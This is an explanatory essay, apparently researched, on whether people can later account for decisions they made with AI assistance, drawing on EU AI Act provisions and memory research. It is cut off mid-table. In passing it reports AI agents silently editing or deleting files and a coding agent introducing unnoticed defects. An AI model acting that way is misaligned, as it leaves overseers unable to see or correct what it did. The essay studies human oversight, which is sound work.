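# Can people reconstruct the reasoning behind AI-assisted decisions after time has passed and the AI is gone?

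## When people must account for an AI-assisted decision later

People in many occupations, including clinicians, benefits caseworkers, software developers and consultants, now decide cases by accepting, amending or rejecting an AI system's recommendation. Some must explain a decision weeks or months later because of an appeal, an audit or an inquiry, when the AI system may no longer be available. Whether they can still give the reasoning they used is an old question about memory as well as a question about AI.

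Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office is handling a claim for disability support. An AI assistant condenses the sixty-page file to one page and recommends refusal, chiefly because a physiotherapist's note records that the claimant walks to his appointments. The file also holds a letter from his family doctor saying that he cannot stand for more than ten minutes, but the assistant's page gives this only half a sentence. The caseworker reads the page, checks that the physiotherapist's note matches it, and refuses the claim. Nobody records what she made of the doctor's letter. At the appeal six weeks later, a tribunal member asks her why the note counted for more than the letter. She still has the case file, but the office has changed suppliers, and she no longer has access to the assistant or the page it produced.

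The tribunal wants her evaluative reasoning, meaning the considerations she weighed in judging the recommendation and the claim, and how she weighed them. Temporal separation is the time between a decision and a request to account for it, which here is six weeks. Removal means that she cannot use the assistant, or any equivalent AI, when she answers. The two conditions tend to occur together, but either can occur alone. If a supervisor questioned her in the corridor ten minutes after the refusal, she would have to answer without the assistant but after almost no delay. A hearing at which she could reopen the assistant would involve only the delay. Test materials are whatever she may consult while she answers. Here that is the case file, but in another office it might include her own notes or a transcript of her exchange with the assistant.

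She is a practitioner who makes such decisions as part of her work, and the tribunal is not examining her general competence. She might judge the next claim very well without assistance and still be unable to say why she refused this one.

Such questions arise in clinical review as well as in appeals. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, her organisation may have to show what she saw, what confidence score the system displayed and which version of the model was running. A log can hold all of this, but not her reasons for disagreeing unless she recorded them.

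Inspectors and auditors also ask questions. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Officials of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems, may now enter the premises of a company under its supervision, ask staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers. A company that fails to give correct or complete answers risks periodic penalty payments. The AI Office can penalise an infringement up to five years after it occurs, so officials may ask about events from years earlier. Their questions concern the company's compliance with the Act more than any single decision, but employees will have to answer them partly from memory.

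Decisions may be hardest to account for in incident inquiries, because the decision in question can be so small. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who work with AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) and approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. The paper also notes that agents may silently edit or delete files. An inquiry into a lost database could easily trace the loss to one of dozens of prompts that a developer approved that day.

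### Overseeing a system and answering for a decision

People keeping watch over an AI system are usually said to be providing human oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe this as a deliberate activity, which organisations often assign explicitly. In their account, one or more people monitor what an AI system does and produces, and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for action against a risk.

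Drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, Faas and colleagues distinguish synchronous oversight, in which a person watches the system and can intervene in real time, from asynchronous oversight, in which a person reviews logs or carries out audits at intervals. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits before the system runs or between runs. The oversight in Faas and colleagues' own study was asynchronous. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week.

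Like the tribunal, those tutors worked after the event, but they were judging the assistant's conduct and could see all of it on the screen. The caseworker at her appeal has to answer for her own judgement, and the file may contain no record of it. None of the three modes describes her position, because she has finished overseeing and now has to explain what her oversight consisted of.

Accounts of what makes oversight effective also cover only the moment of decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it (epistemic access), self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Someone too tired or too drunk to be in charge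 of what they do lacks self-control. The caseworker could meet all four conditions on the morning of the refusal and still be unable to explain the decision to the tribunal six weeks later. A careless overseer with a good memory, meanwhile, could accurately report what little reasoning they did.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether people can realistically do it at each decision point. The AI Act also leaves open whether people can account for the decision afterwards.

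### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Suppose the benefits office is in the European Union and its supplier sells the assistant for assessing benefit claims. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties under the AI Act, and the high-risk uses in Annex III include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The supplier is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the office is its deployer.

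Article 14 deals with human oversight, and it is mainly a rule about design. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the Commission's online edition of the amended law, a provider must develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

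- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14's item on automation bias expressly mentions recommendations for human decisions, so the article covers the caseworker's situation. Some theorists define oversight differently. According to Faas and colleagues, Baum and Laux consider a person who must approve every output to be part of the process, and they hold that a person who gives that approval as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

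All five abilities apply while the system is in use. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even then, it doesn't require anyone to be able to describe the verification later.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person may demand that a deployer explain a decision it has already made on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than under its second point. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements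 of the decision were. The right is subject to exceptions in Union or national law, and it applies only where Union law does not otherwise provide the same right.

Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says people often need such an explanation before they can seek compensation or go to court, and the European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But the duty to explain falls on the office. The office would meet its duty under Article 86 with a clear and accurate letter, even if one of the caseworker's colleagues drafted it from the file without ever having seen the claim.

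So neither article requires the overseer to remember anything about the decision. Even if the caseworker recalls nothing, the provider can supply a tool that is easy to override and the office can send the claimant a proper explanation, without a breach of either article. Her memory matters when the file does not show why the note outweighed the letter, because she is then the only person who might know. Separate duties to keep logs affect how often that happens, and the rules courts apply to reasons an authority first offers after the decision affect how much weight her answer carries.

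The dates are complicated, and for the caseworker they matter a good deal. The AI Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. Article 14 belongs to a part of the Act, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, that the Omnibus postponed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sets the old dates beside the new:

| High-risk systems | Original date for Article 14 | Date after the Omnibus |
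|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as benefits decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to Annex I products where existing product law protects people equally well. The oversight rules for a clinician using an AI medical device may therefore be in medical device law. Her patient has no rights under Article 86 unless Annex III also lists the system.

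The Act's duties do not apply to operators of a system that was put on the market before the new date, unless its design has changed significantly since. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. If the caseworker's office buys its assistant in early 2027 and the supplier does not significantly change the design, the office has until that date to comply.

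Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, where it appears. But it does not cover any decisions yet. According to a working paper on the original proposal in the files of the Council of the EU, the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed, and no system counts as high-risk until it applies. A claimant whom the office refuses in the autumn of 2026 therefore cannot yet use Article 86 to get an explanation. The grace period for older systems covers the whole Regulation, so it would seem to delay Article 86 for them too, though the text does not state this explicitly.

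### Where the reasoning can go missing

Suppose the caseworker tells the tribunal that she does not remember why the note outweighed the letter. She may never have taken in the reason, she may have forgotten it since, or the tribunal's question may not have brought it back to mind. Whether people can reconstruct an AI-assisted decision depends on the same three stages, which memory researchers call encoding, storage and retrieval.

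The caseworker may never have weighed the letter. If she read the assistant's page, opened one document and signed, she had no reasoning about the letter to recall, and a tribunal would have learned just as little by questioning her that same afternoon. Oversight work can easily leave people in this position. In design workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left them less than fifteen seconds for each and frustrated them. The workshops were about interface design and did not test memory, but a participant could probably have said little about any one mark a month later. The assistant's page may also have determined what the caseworker saw as the issues in the claim before she opened the file. Baum and Laux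 call oversight hybrid when the system's representation of a case forms part of the overseer's own judgement of it.

She may instead have weighed the doctor's letter but preferred the physiotherapist's evidence, perhaps because the letter was two years old and the physiotherapist had seen the claimant the month before. Over the next six weeks she handled other claims, many of which also had a doctor's letter and a therapist's note, and she forgot the details of this one or confused them with the others.

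The decision-maker's memory may also be intact, but a question as broad as "Why did you refuse?" may not bring it back at the hearing. She might recall the whole train of thought if she were asked about the date of the letter or shown the half-sentence in which the assistant mentioned it. But such reminders can also mislead. With the letter in front of her, she can see that it is old and give its age as her reason, whether or not she thought of it at the time.

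The remedy depends on which of these happened. If she took nothing in, an earlier hearing would not help the tribunal, and the office would have to change how its staff work with recommendations. If she forgot the reasoning, a two-line note on the day of the refusal might have preserved it. If she still remembered it but the hearing did not draw it out, better questions or a fuller set of papers could still do so. A researcher who questions people once, six weeks later, with a single set of papers, will see the same poor answers in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the researcher would have to question some people straight after the decision and others later, and vary the papers they can consult.

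## Reconstruction, re-derivation and rationalisation

At the hearing, the caseworker answers that the doctor's letter was two years old, while the physiotherapist had seen the claimant only a month earlier. Her answer makes sense and matches the dates in the file, but the tribunal still does not know whether she thought of the letter's age when she refused the claim.

Her answer is a reconstruction of her reasoning only if it meets three conditions:

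- it concerns this decision, rather than claims of this kind in general;
- it matches the reasoning she used;
- it depends, at least partly, on her memory of that reasoning.

"We go by the most recent evidence" would not be specific to this decision, since she could say it about a claim she had never seen. It is harder to establish whether an answer matches the original reasoning and whether she is remembering it, because any of four histories could lead her to give the answer about the letter's age in the same words.

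She may have noticed the date on the morning of the refusal and now remember doing so. She may remember nothing, but have reread the file the night before the hearing and worked out that an old letter deserves less weight, which is re-derivation. Or she may have skimmed the letter on the morning of the refusal, missed the date and followed the assistant's page. When the tribunal asks for her reason, the date seems the obvious one, and she comes to believe that it was hers. This is rationalisation, and it differs from lying because she is sincere. Finally, she may not recall her reason until a tribunal member asks whether the letter's age mattered, and then correctly say that it was the reason.

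| What lies behind the answer | Concerns this decision | Matches the reasoning used | Depends on memory of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers (reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She works it out from the file (re-derivation) | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| She sincerely gives a reason she never used (rationalisation) | Yes | No | No |
| She agrees when someone suggests the reason (recognition) | Yes | Yes | Only if she would have rejected a wrong suggestion |

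A careful reader of the file will often arrive at the reasons the caseworker used, because they are the good ones. An accurate account from the caseworker is therefore not enough to show that they remember their reasoning, since a colleague could have re-derived an equally accurate account from the file.

Re-derivation is harmless as long as she says she is working from the file. If she mistakes the reasons she has just worked out for the ones she had six weeks ago, and they are different, she is rationalising. A real answer may well be a mixture. She might remember the date, work out from the file what the physiotherapist's note implied, and add a reason that did not occur to her at the time.

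If she only recognises the reason when it is suggested to her, a bare "yes" is weak evidence, since she might have said yes to any sensible suggestion. The evidence would be stronger if she accepted the letter's age but rejected an equally plausible reason that she had not used. That would show that she remembered something she could not produce unprompted, but it would not be reconstruction, because she still would not have given an account of her own.

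### Remembering a case and being good at the job

Case memory is what a person remembers about a particular decision, while general skill is the ability to judge new cases without assistance. A person can have one without the other. An experienced caseworker may judge forty claims a week well and remember none of them a month later. A trainee may remember her first refusal for years and still not know how to weigh a therapist's note against a doctor's letter in the next claim. Studies that take an assistant away and then give people new problems measure general skill, but not what people remember of earlier decisions.

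Practice may even make people less able to explain how they reach a judgement. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people become less aware of the intermediate steps of a task as they repeat it. In one of those experiments, Dean and Martin had people learn word pairs that they could connect through a word from an earlier list. Most participants reported using such a link, but those who practised for ten extra trials reported it significantly less often. An experienced person who sees at a glance that a letter is out of date may likewise have few steps to remember.

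Experts can also use general knowledge to give a correct account of their reasoning in a case they don't remember. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. Their answers at least partly matched the weights that researchers calculated from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these professionals could have given the same answers before seeing any of the cases, because their training had taught them what the weights should be.

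### Does a fluent account show that she remembers?

It is natural to believe a witness who answers readily and in detail. The argument behind that trust runs roughly as follows:

1. The caseworker's account of her reasons is fluent, detailed and confident.
2. People cannot talk like that about reasons they never had.
3. So the reasons she gives are the ones she used.
4. She could give the reasons she used only by remembering them.
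5. So she has retained her reasoning.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used card tricks to test whether people can talk fluently about reasons they never had. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent). Even participants who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

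Three raters, who did not know which faces the experimenter had swapped, then examined the reasons. They found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between reasons for swapped faces and reasons for faces that participants had really chosen. Some reasons could only have come from the photograph in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited her dark hair. But a few could only have come from memory of the original choice, as when someone holding the picture of a solemn face said that they had liked the smile.

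These were quick choices about strangers' faces, and the explanations averaged fewer than forty characters, so the task was very different from testifying at a tribunal. The group has since tested other kinds of choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) turned to a weightier subject, moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had opposed government surveillance of e-mail might now be on record as supporting it.

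Participants noticed a little under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just expressed. People with strong opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but they missed 31 per cent of reversals even when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

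During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered an average of 6.8 of the twelve answers that each of 113 participants gave to political questions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to justify, and 92 per cent of participants accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 among 47 people with unaltered answers. Hall and colleagues describe 48 per cent as open to changing sides, though that figure includes the 12 per cent who were undecided throughout.

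The political result did not hold in Argentina, where *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik et al., 2017) found no shift in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they did not detect the alteration. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* likewise reports evidence of covert detection, from pupil measurements and behaviour. People may therefore register alterations that they do not report, but a tribunal has access only to what they report.

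The experiments show that people can talk fluently about reasons they never had, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. The experimenters gave participants false evidence of what they had chosen, whereas the caseworker did refuse the claim and nobody is deceiving her about it. Forgetting her reasoning would not necessarily make her accept whatever version of it she is given. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that forgetting alone does not produce the effect seen in the experiments.

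Her situation does resemble theirs in one respect. *Depolarizing American voters*, which describes experiments that gave American voters false feedback on their survey answers, suggests that people treat their recorded answers as behaviour to interpret, and infer the reasons behind them. The caseworker could do the same with a refusal letter that carries her signature, and the inference may last. In two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), false beliefs about one's earlier views, together with the invented reasoning that supports them, led to lasting changes of attitude. If a supervisor questions her before the tribunal does, she may come to the hearing remembering the explanation she gave the supervisor.

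### Accurate accounts without memory

The argument's other weak point is the claim that she could give her real reasons only by remembering them. Nisbett and Wilson are best known for showing how wrong people can be about what influenced them, but they also showed how people can identify those influences correctly without relying on memory.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it.

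Remembering the relevant facts did not necessarily help people explain their answers. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. The caseworker might remember every line of the assistant's page and still be wrong about how much it influenced her.

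Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that compared people's reports of what had influenced their judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The experimenters varied five things, including whether the file described her excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how each had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, predicted how facts like these would affect ratings.

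On intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the outsiders' predictions correlated 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about the same. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups applied the same common theories about what makes people seem clever or likeable. They propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer given only a general description of the situation.

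The caseworker would be compared with colleagues who never handled the claim but read the same papers. The fresh-reader baseline is how closely their reconstructions match a record of her original reasoning. Only a closer match from her would suggest that memory contributed anything.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its striking correlations suggest. Each correlation is calculated from five pairs of averages, one for each factor the experimenters varied, so it cannot show whether any individual knew her own reasons. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The proposed comparison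 with outsiders is still useful whichever side is right about the data.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people questioned within minutes, often seconds. Nisbett and Wilson predict, but did not test, that accounts become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what influenced them and rely on general theories instead.

By the time of an appeal, the caseworker may also know how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people short descriptions of events, such as the British war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it more likely than those who were not, even when it was false. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the description seemed relevant to them. When he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending, they overestimated how much they would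 have foreseen.

Fischhoff's participants were judging historical events, not recalling their own decisions, so applying his findings to the caseworker is an inference. If she learns that the claimant has since collapsed in a queue, the doctor's letter may seem so important that she feels sure she gave it careful thought. Her account would be sincere, but it would make the original decision look more careful or more careless than it was.

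### When can people's reports be trusted?

Ericsson and Simon accept most of these findings but dispute what follows from them. In their model, whatever people attend to stays in short-term memory for a few seconds, and some of it passes into long-term memory. People can report it reliably if it is still in short-term memory or if the question helps them retrieve it from long-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may well be wrong.

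On this view, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed used the wrong questions. An experimenter might ask why someone had accepted more electric shocks than average, when the person had never compared themselves with anyone else and so had no comparison to remember. Other questions contained enough background for people to answer without searching their memories, or came too late for short-term memory to help. When researchers asked about specific thoughts at the right moment, people gave much better answers. In a card-sorting study by Schwartz, people gave reasons that fitted their choices on all but two of 1,962 trials.

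The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to, what they intended, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. On both their account and Ericsson and Simon's, the caseworker could know that she had looked at the letter and thought it old. Neither pair would expect her to know whether she would have decided differently if the assistant had put the letter first.

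*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses this distinction to challenge sceptical readings of the stocking study. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with both reasoning and looking back. If that is right, the shoppers' ignorance of how position affected their choice tells us little about whether they could observe themselves deciding. This is less reassuring for the caseworker, because after six weeks she can only look back.

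Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to repair the argument from fluency. Someone could easily say that they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals without remembering anything. If they immediately name particular goals, and these fit other evidence of how they solved the problem, their answer is much harder to explain without memory. Detail alone is not enough, since the people holding the wrong photographs gave as much of it as anyone. The detail has to agree with independent evidence that the person could not simply have read in the file.

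They are less optimistic about longer intervals. They describe an experiment in which A. Wilson (not Nisbett's co-author) had people write down the rules they were using to sort items, then sort the items again from those written rules a week later. The new sorts were closer to those of strangers working from the same rules than to the participants' own original sorts. Agreement was high in all comparisons, so the loss was modest. But the participants had evidently known something on the first day that they did not write down, and they did not recover it when they used their notes a week later.

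### Is a good re-derivation enough?

A tribunal member might fairly ask why the caseworker's original reasoning matters. The letter is old and the note is recent, and if those facts justify the refusal, they do so regardless of what the caseworker was thinking.

This is largely right for deciding the appeal. The claimant's entitlement depends on his health, and a careful fresh reading of the file can reveal that the refusal was wrong, whereas remembering bad reasoning perfectly would not correct the decision. If an office requires staff to give their original reasons six weeks later, it will get answers, but it may have no way to tell memories from sincere inventions. It might do better to accept an open re-derivation from someone who says, "I don't remember, but this is how I read the file now."

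If re-deriving the decision is enough, nobody needs to call the caseworker. A colleague could do it, perhaps better, having no decision to defend. The caseworker's own reasoning matters because a decision can be justified even though the person who made it had unacceptable reasons. She might have refused the claim because the claimant was rude on the telephone, or because the assistant recommended refusal and it was the end of the day. The re-derivation would read the same whatever her reasons had been. Even if the claimant was not entitled to the money, he would still have a grievance, because nobody had properly considered his case. Courts have their own rules about reasons given late, but whatever those rules are, a justification for the decision can differ from the reasons she actually had.

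It matters even more to an office that relies on her to catch the assistant's mistakes. Suppose she approves fifty sound recommendations without looking at the evidence. A colleague could re-derive all fifty decisions, and the office would believe its safeguard was working until the fifty-first recommendation turned out to be wrong. Re-derivation tests the recommendation but provides almost no evidence of whether she checked it.

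Even as a test of the recommendation, a re-derivation is weak when the reader is unwilling to disagree. A reader who already knows that the office refused the claim will probably find support for a refusal in a sixty-page file, and might have found support for an award just as easily. A re-derivation is much stronger evidence if the reader does not know the original decision.

The shoppers did not fully know why they chose their stockings, but it seems to me too strong to conclude from such evidence that nobody fully knows their own reasons, and that asking whether a decision rested on acceptable ones therefore sets an impossible standard.

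The tribunal needs to know whether the caseworker considered the doctor's letter and what she made of it, not everything that influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson, like Ericsson and Simon, think that a person can know such things at the time. An office that wants to know both whether the file supports a refusal and how the caseworker reasoned could ask different people. A colleague who does not know the outcome could judge the file, and the caseworker could say what she remembers of her reasoning, with "nothing" as an acceptable answer.

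## Reasoning a person did and reasoning a person was given

If the caseworker never weighed the doctor's letter, "nothing" is an accurate answer, and no reminder at the hearing can bring back a thought she did not have. She may still remember that morning well, know that the page recommended refusal because of the physiotherapist's note, and be able to repeat the argument almost word for word. But she would be repeating reasoning she was given, when the tribunal had asked for her own.

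How much of her own reasoning she can later remember depends on how she used the page. If she copied the verdict, she can recall only that she agreed. If she read the explanation and found it convincing, she did some thinking, but only about points the assistant had selected. If she checked the explanation against the file, she may remember making that comparison herself. If she read the file and formed a view before opening the page, she had reasons of her own, even if the assistant later changed her mind.

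Checking gives her something to remember only about what she checked. She compared the page with the physiotherapist's note and they matched, so she can truthfully tell the tribunal that she checked the evidence, although she did nothing with the letter. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed them while remaining highly confident, and their checks were often too generic to reveal the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person said even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. The study measured oversight as it happened, not case memory or general skill. But anyone who oversaw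 the agent in this way would later remember checking its work and have little to say about the defect.

### Working something out and being told it

People usually remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some people read the word pair "hot–cold", while others see "hot–c___" and supply the second word. Those who supply the word tend to remember it better later.

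Memory also depends on depth of processing, which is how far people engage with the meaning of the material. Someone who judges whether a word is pleasant will probably remember it better than someone who checks whether it contains the letter "e". Intending to remember makes little difference. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites experiments by Hyde and Jenkins in which people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many of them whether or not they had been told to learn them. If that holds for casework, a warning that a tribunal may ask questions will help the caseworker remember only if it changes how she reads the file.

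These findings come largely from lists of words, which are very different from a judgement about conflicting medical evidence. But they concern memory for particular items, so they are closer to case memory than most research on AI assistance, which measures general skill. The difference matters because, as Trattner also notes, what people learn carries over to a test to the extent that the test demands the same kind of processing. Often comparing the dates of documents gives a caseworker practice at comparing dates, but it does not necessarily make her better at telling a tribunal about one such comparison.

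### A model of checking and forgetting

Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, has turned this research into a mathematical model of how people learn to judge evidence while using an assistant. He released it in October 2026 as a non-peer-reviewed preprint that contains no data from real people.

In the setting he describes, a person reads a claim and the evidence for it, sees the assistant's verdict and responds. The person then reads a correct explanation from another source, which names the rule that decides the claim. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink boosts performance in people who rarely exercise, when its only trial tested trained athletes. The rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. A check is an attempt to apply the deciding rule to the evidence before reading the explanation. The attempt counts even if it leads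 to the wrong answer, but copying the right answer from the assistant does not.

The first part of the model is how reliable the person believes the assistant to be:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\kappa \rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the reliability someone has told them to expect, $\kappa$ is the number of verdicts that statement is worth to them, and $m$ is how many of the $n$ verdicts they have seen proved right. Suppose a supplier tells a trainee that its assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and she gives this the weight of 10 verdicts. After she sees 20 verdicts, all correct, her estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 28/30, so she now expects one error in fifteen verdicts instead of one in five.

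The more reliable she thinks the assistant is, the less likely she is to check it. Whether she checks also depends on the effort involved and her confidence in her own judgement. Trattner uses an exact curve in his simulations but does not commit himself to it. With values from the middle of the ranges he tried, an average person would check 62 per cent of verdicts when she expects one error in five, and 24 per cent when she expects one in fifteen. She also has to check if the task cannot be completed by copying the verdict.

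Each claim she practises on adds a trace to her memory of the rule. The trace has a weight of 1 if she checked the evidence, and a much smaller weight, $\varepsilon$, if she only read the explanation. Traces fade with time. In a simplified version of the model, where every trace decays at the same rate $d$ and she knew nothing of the rule beforehand, the strength of the rule is

$$A = \ln\left(\sum_j w_j\, t_j^{-d}\right)$$

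where $w_j$ is the weight of each trace and $t_j$ its age.

Suppose two trainees each practise the rule on eight claims in a single day and sit a test 90 days later. One checks all eight claims, while the other reads all eight explanations without checking anything. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and $d$ be 0.5, with time measured in days. On the day of the test, each check contributes 90<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.105, and each unchecked explanation contributes a tenth of that. The eight checks add up to 0.843, which gives a strength of −0.17. The eight unchecked explanations add up to 0.084, which is less than a single check contributes and gives a strength of −2.47.

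The last step turns strength into the probability that a trainee recognises that a new claim calls for the rule:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/\sigma}}$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of −1 and noise $\sigma$ of 0.5, the trainee who checked has an 84 per cent chance of recognising it and the other trainee has a 5 per cent chance. With a threshold of −3, their chances are over 99 per cent and 74 per cent. These values are arbitrary, and the gap between the trainees depends heavily on them. Trattner's full model is more complicated because the effects of practice last longer when it is spread over several sessions than when it is done in one sitting.

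Trattner simulated the full model with 1,000 sets of parameter values. Simulated people who believed that the assistant was always right checked 16 per cent of its claims. Those told that it sometimes erred checked 40 per cent, and those who also encountered its errors checked 57 per cent. Ninety days later, the warning alone had raised accuracy on new claims by a median of 2.4 percentage points, the warning combined with errors by 3.6, and a task that forced people to check by 5.8. These results follow from Trattner's assumptions and are not evidence that people learn this way.

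Two of those assumptions are especially questionable. Trattner assumes that people learn the same amount from a check whether they made it out of doubt or because the task required it, yet someone who distrusts the assistant may well read the evidence more thoroughly. He also assumes that people learn little from an explanation without checking the evidence. He concedes that this is least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples. The advantage of checking disappears as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1.

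Even if Trattner is right, his theory does not cover the caseworker's situation. It applies to rules that people practise with correct feedback after every claim, and he explicitly excludes everyday oversight, where an assistant's errors may go unnoticed. Nobody tells the caseworker after each refusal whether she was right. The theory also concerns general skill, so it could explain why a caseworker who often checks dates gets better at noticing old letters, but not whether she will remember noticing a particular claimant's letter. She can practise a rule on every file but may think about that letter only once.

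### When an explanation comes with the answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people absorb the reasons for an AI's recommendation when the AI explains them. The study was done before chatbots became common. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact appeared in three different questions, one before the participant had any help from the AI, one with its help and one afterwards. The AI was simulated and always right.

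Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each comparing a different form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI. With one kind, people learned only whether their answer was right, and with the other they also received an explanation after answering. The table gives the average learning score. For someone who improved, the score is the share of the possible improvement they achieved, so going from 50 to 75 per cent correct would give a score of 0.5.

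| What the assistant provided | Learning with the assistant | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when also given an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Recommendation and explanation after the person's own answer (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
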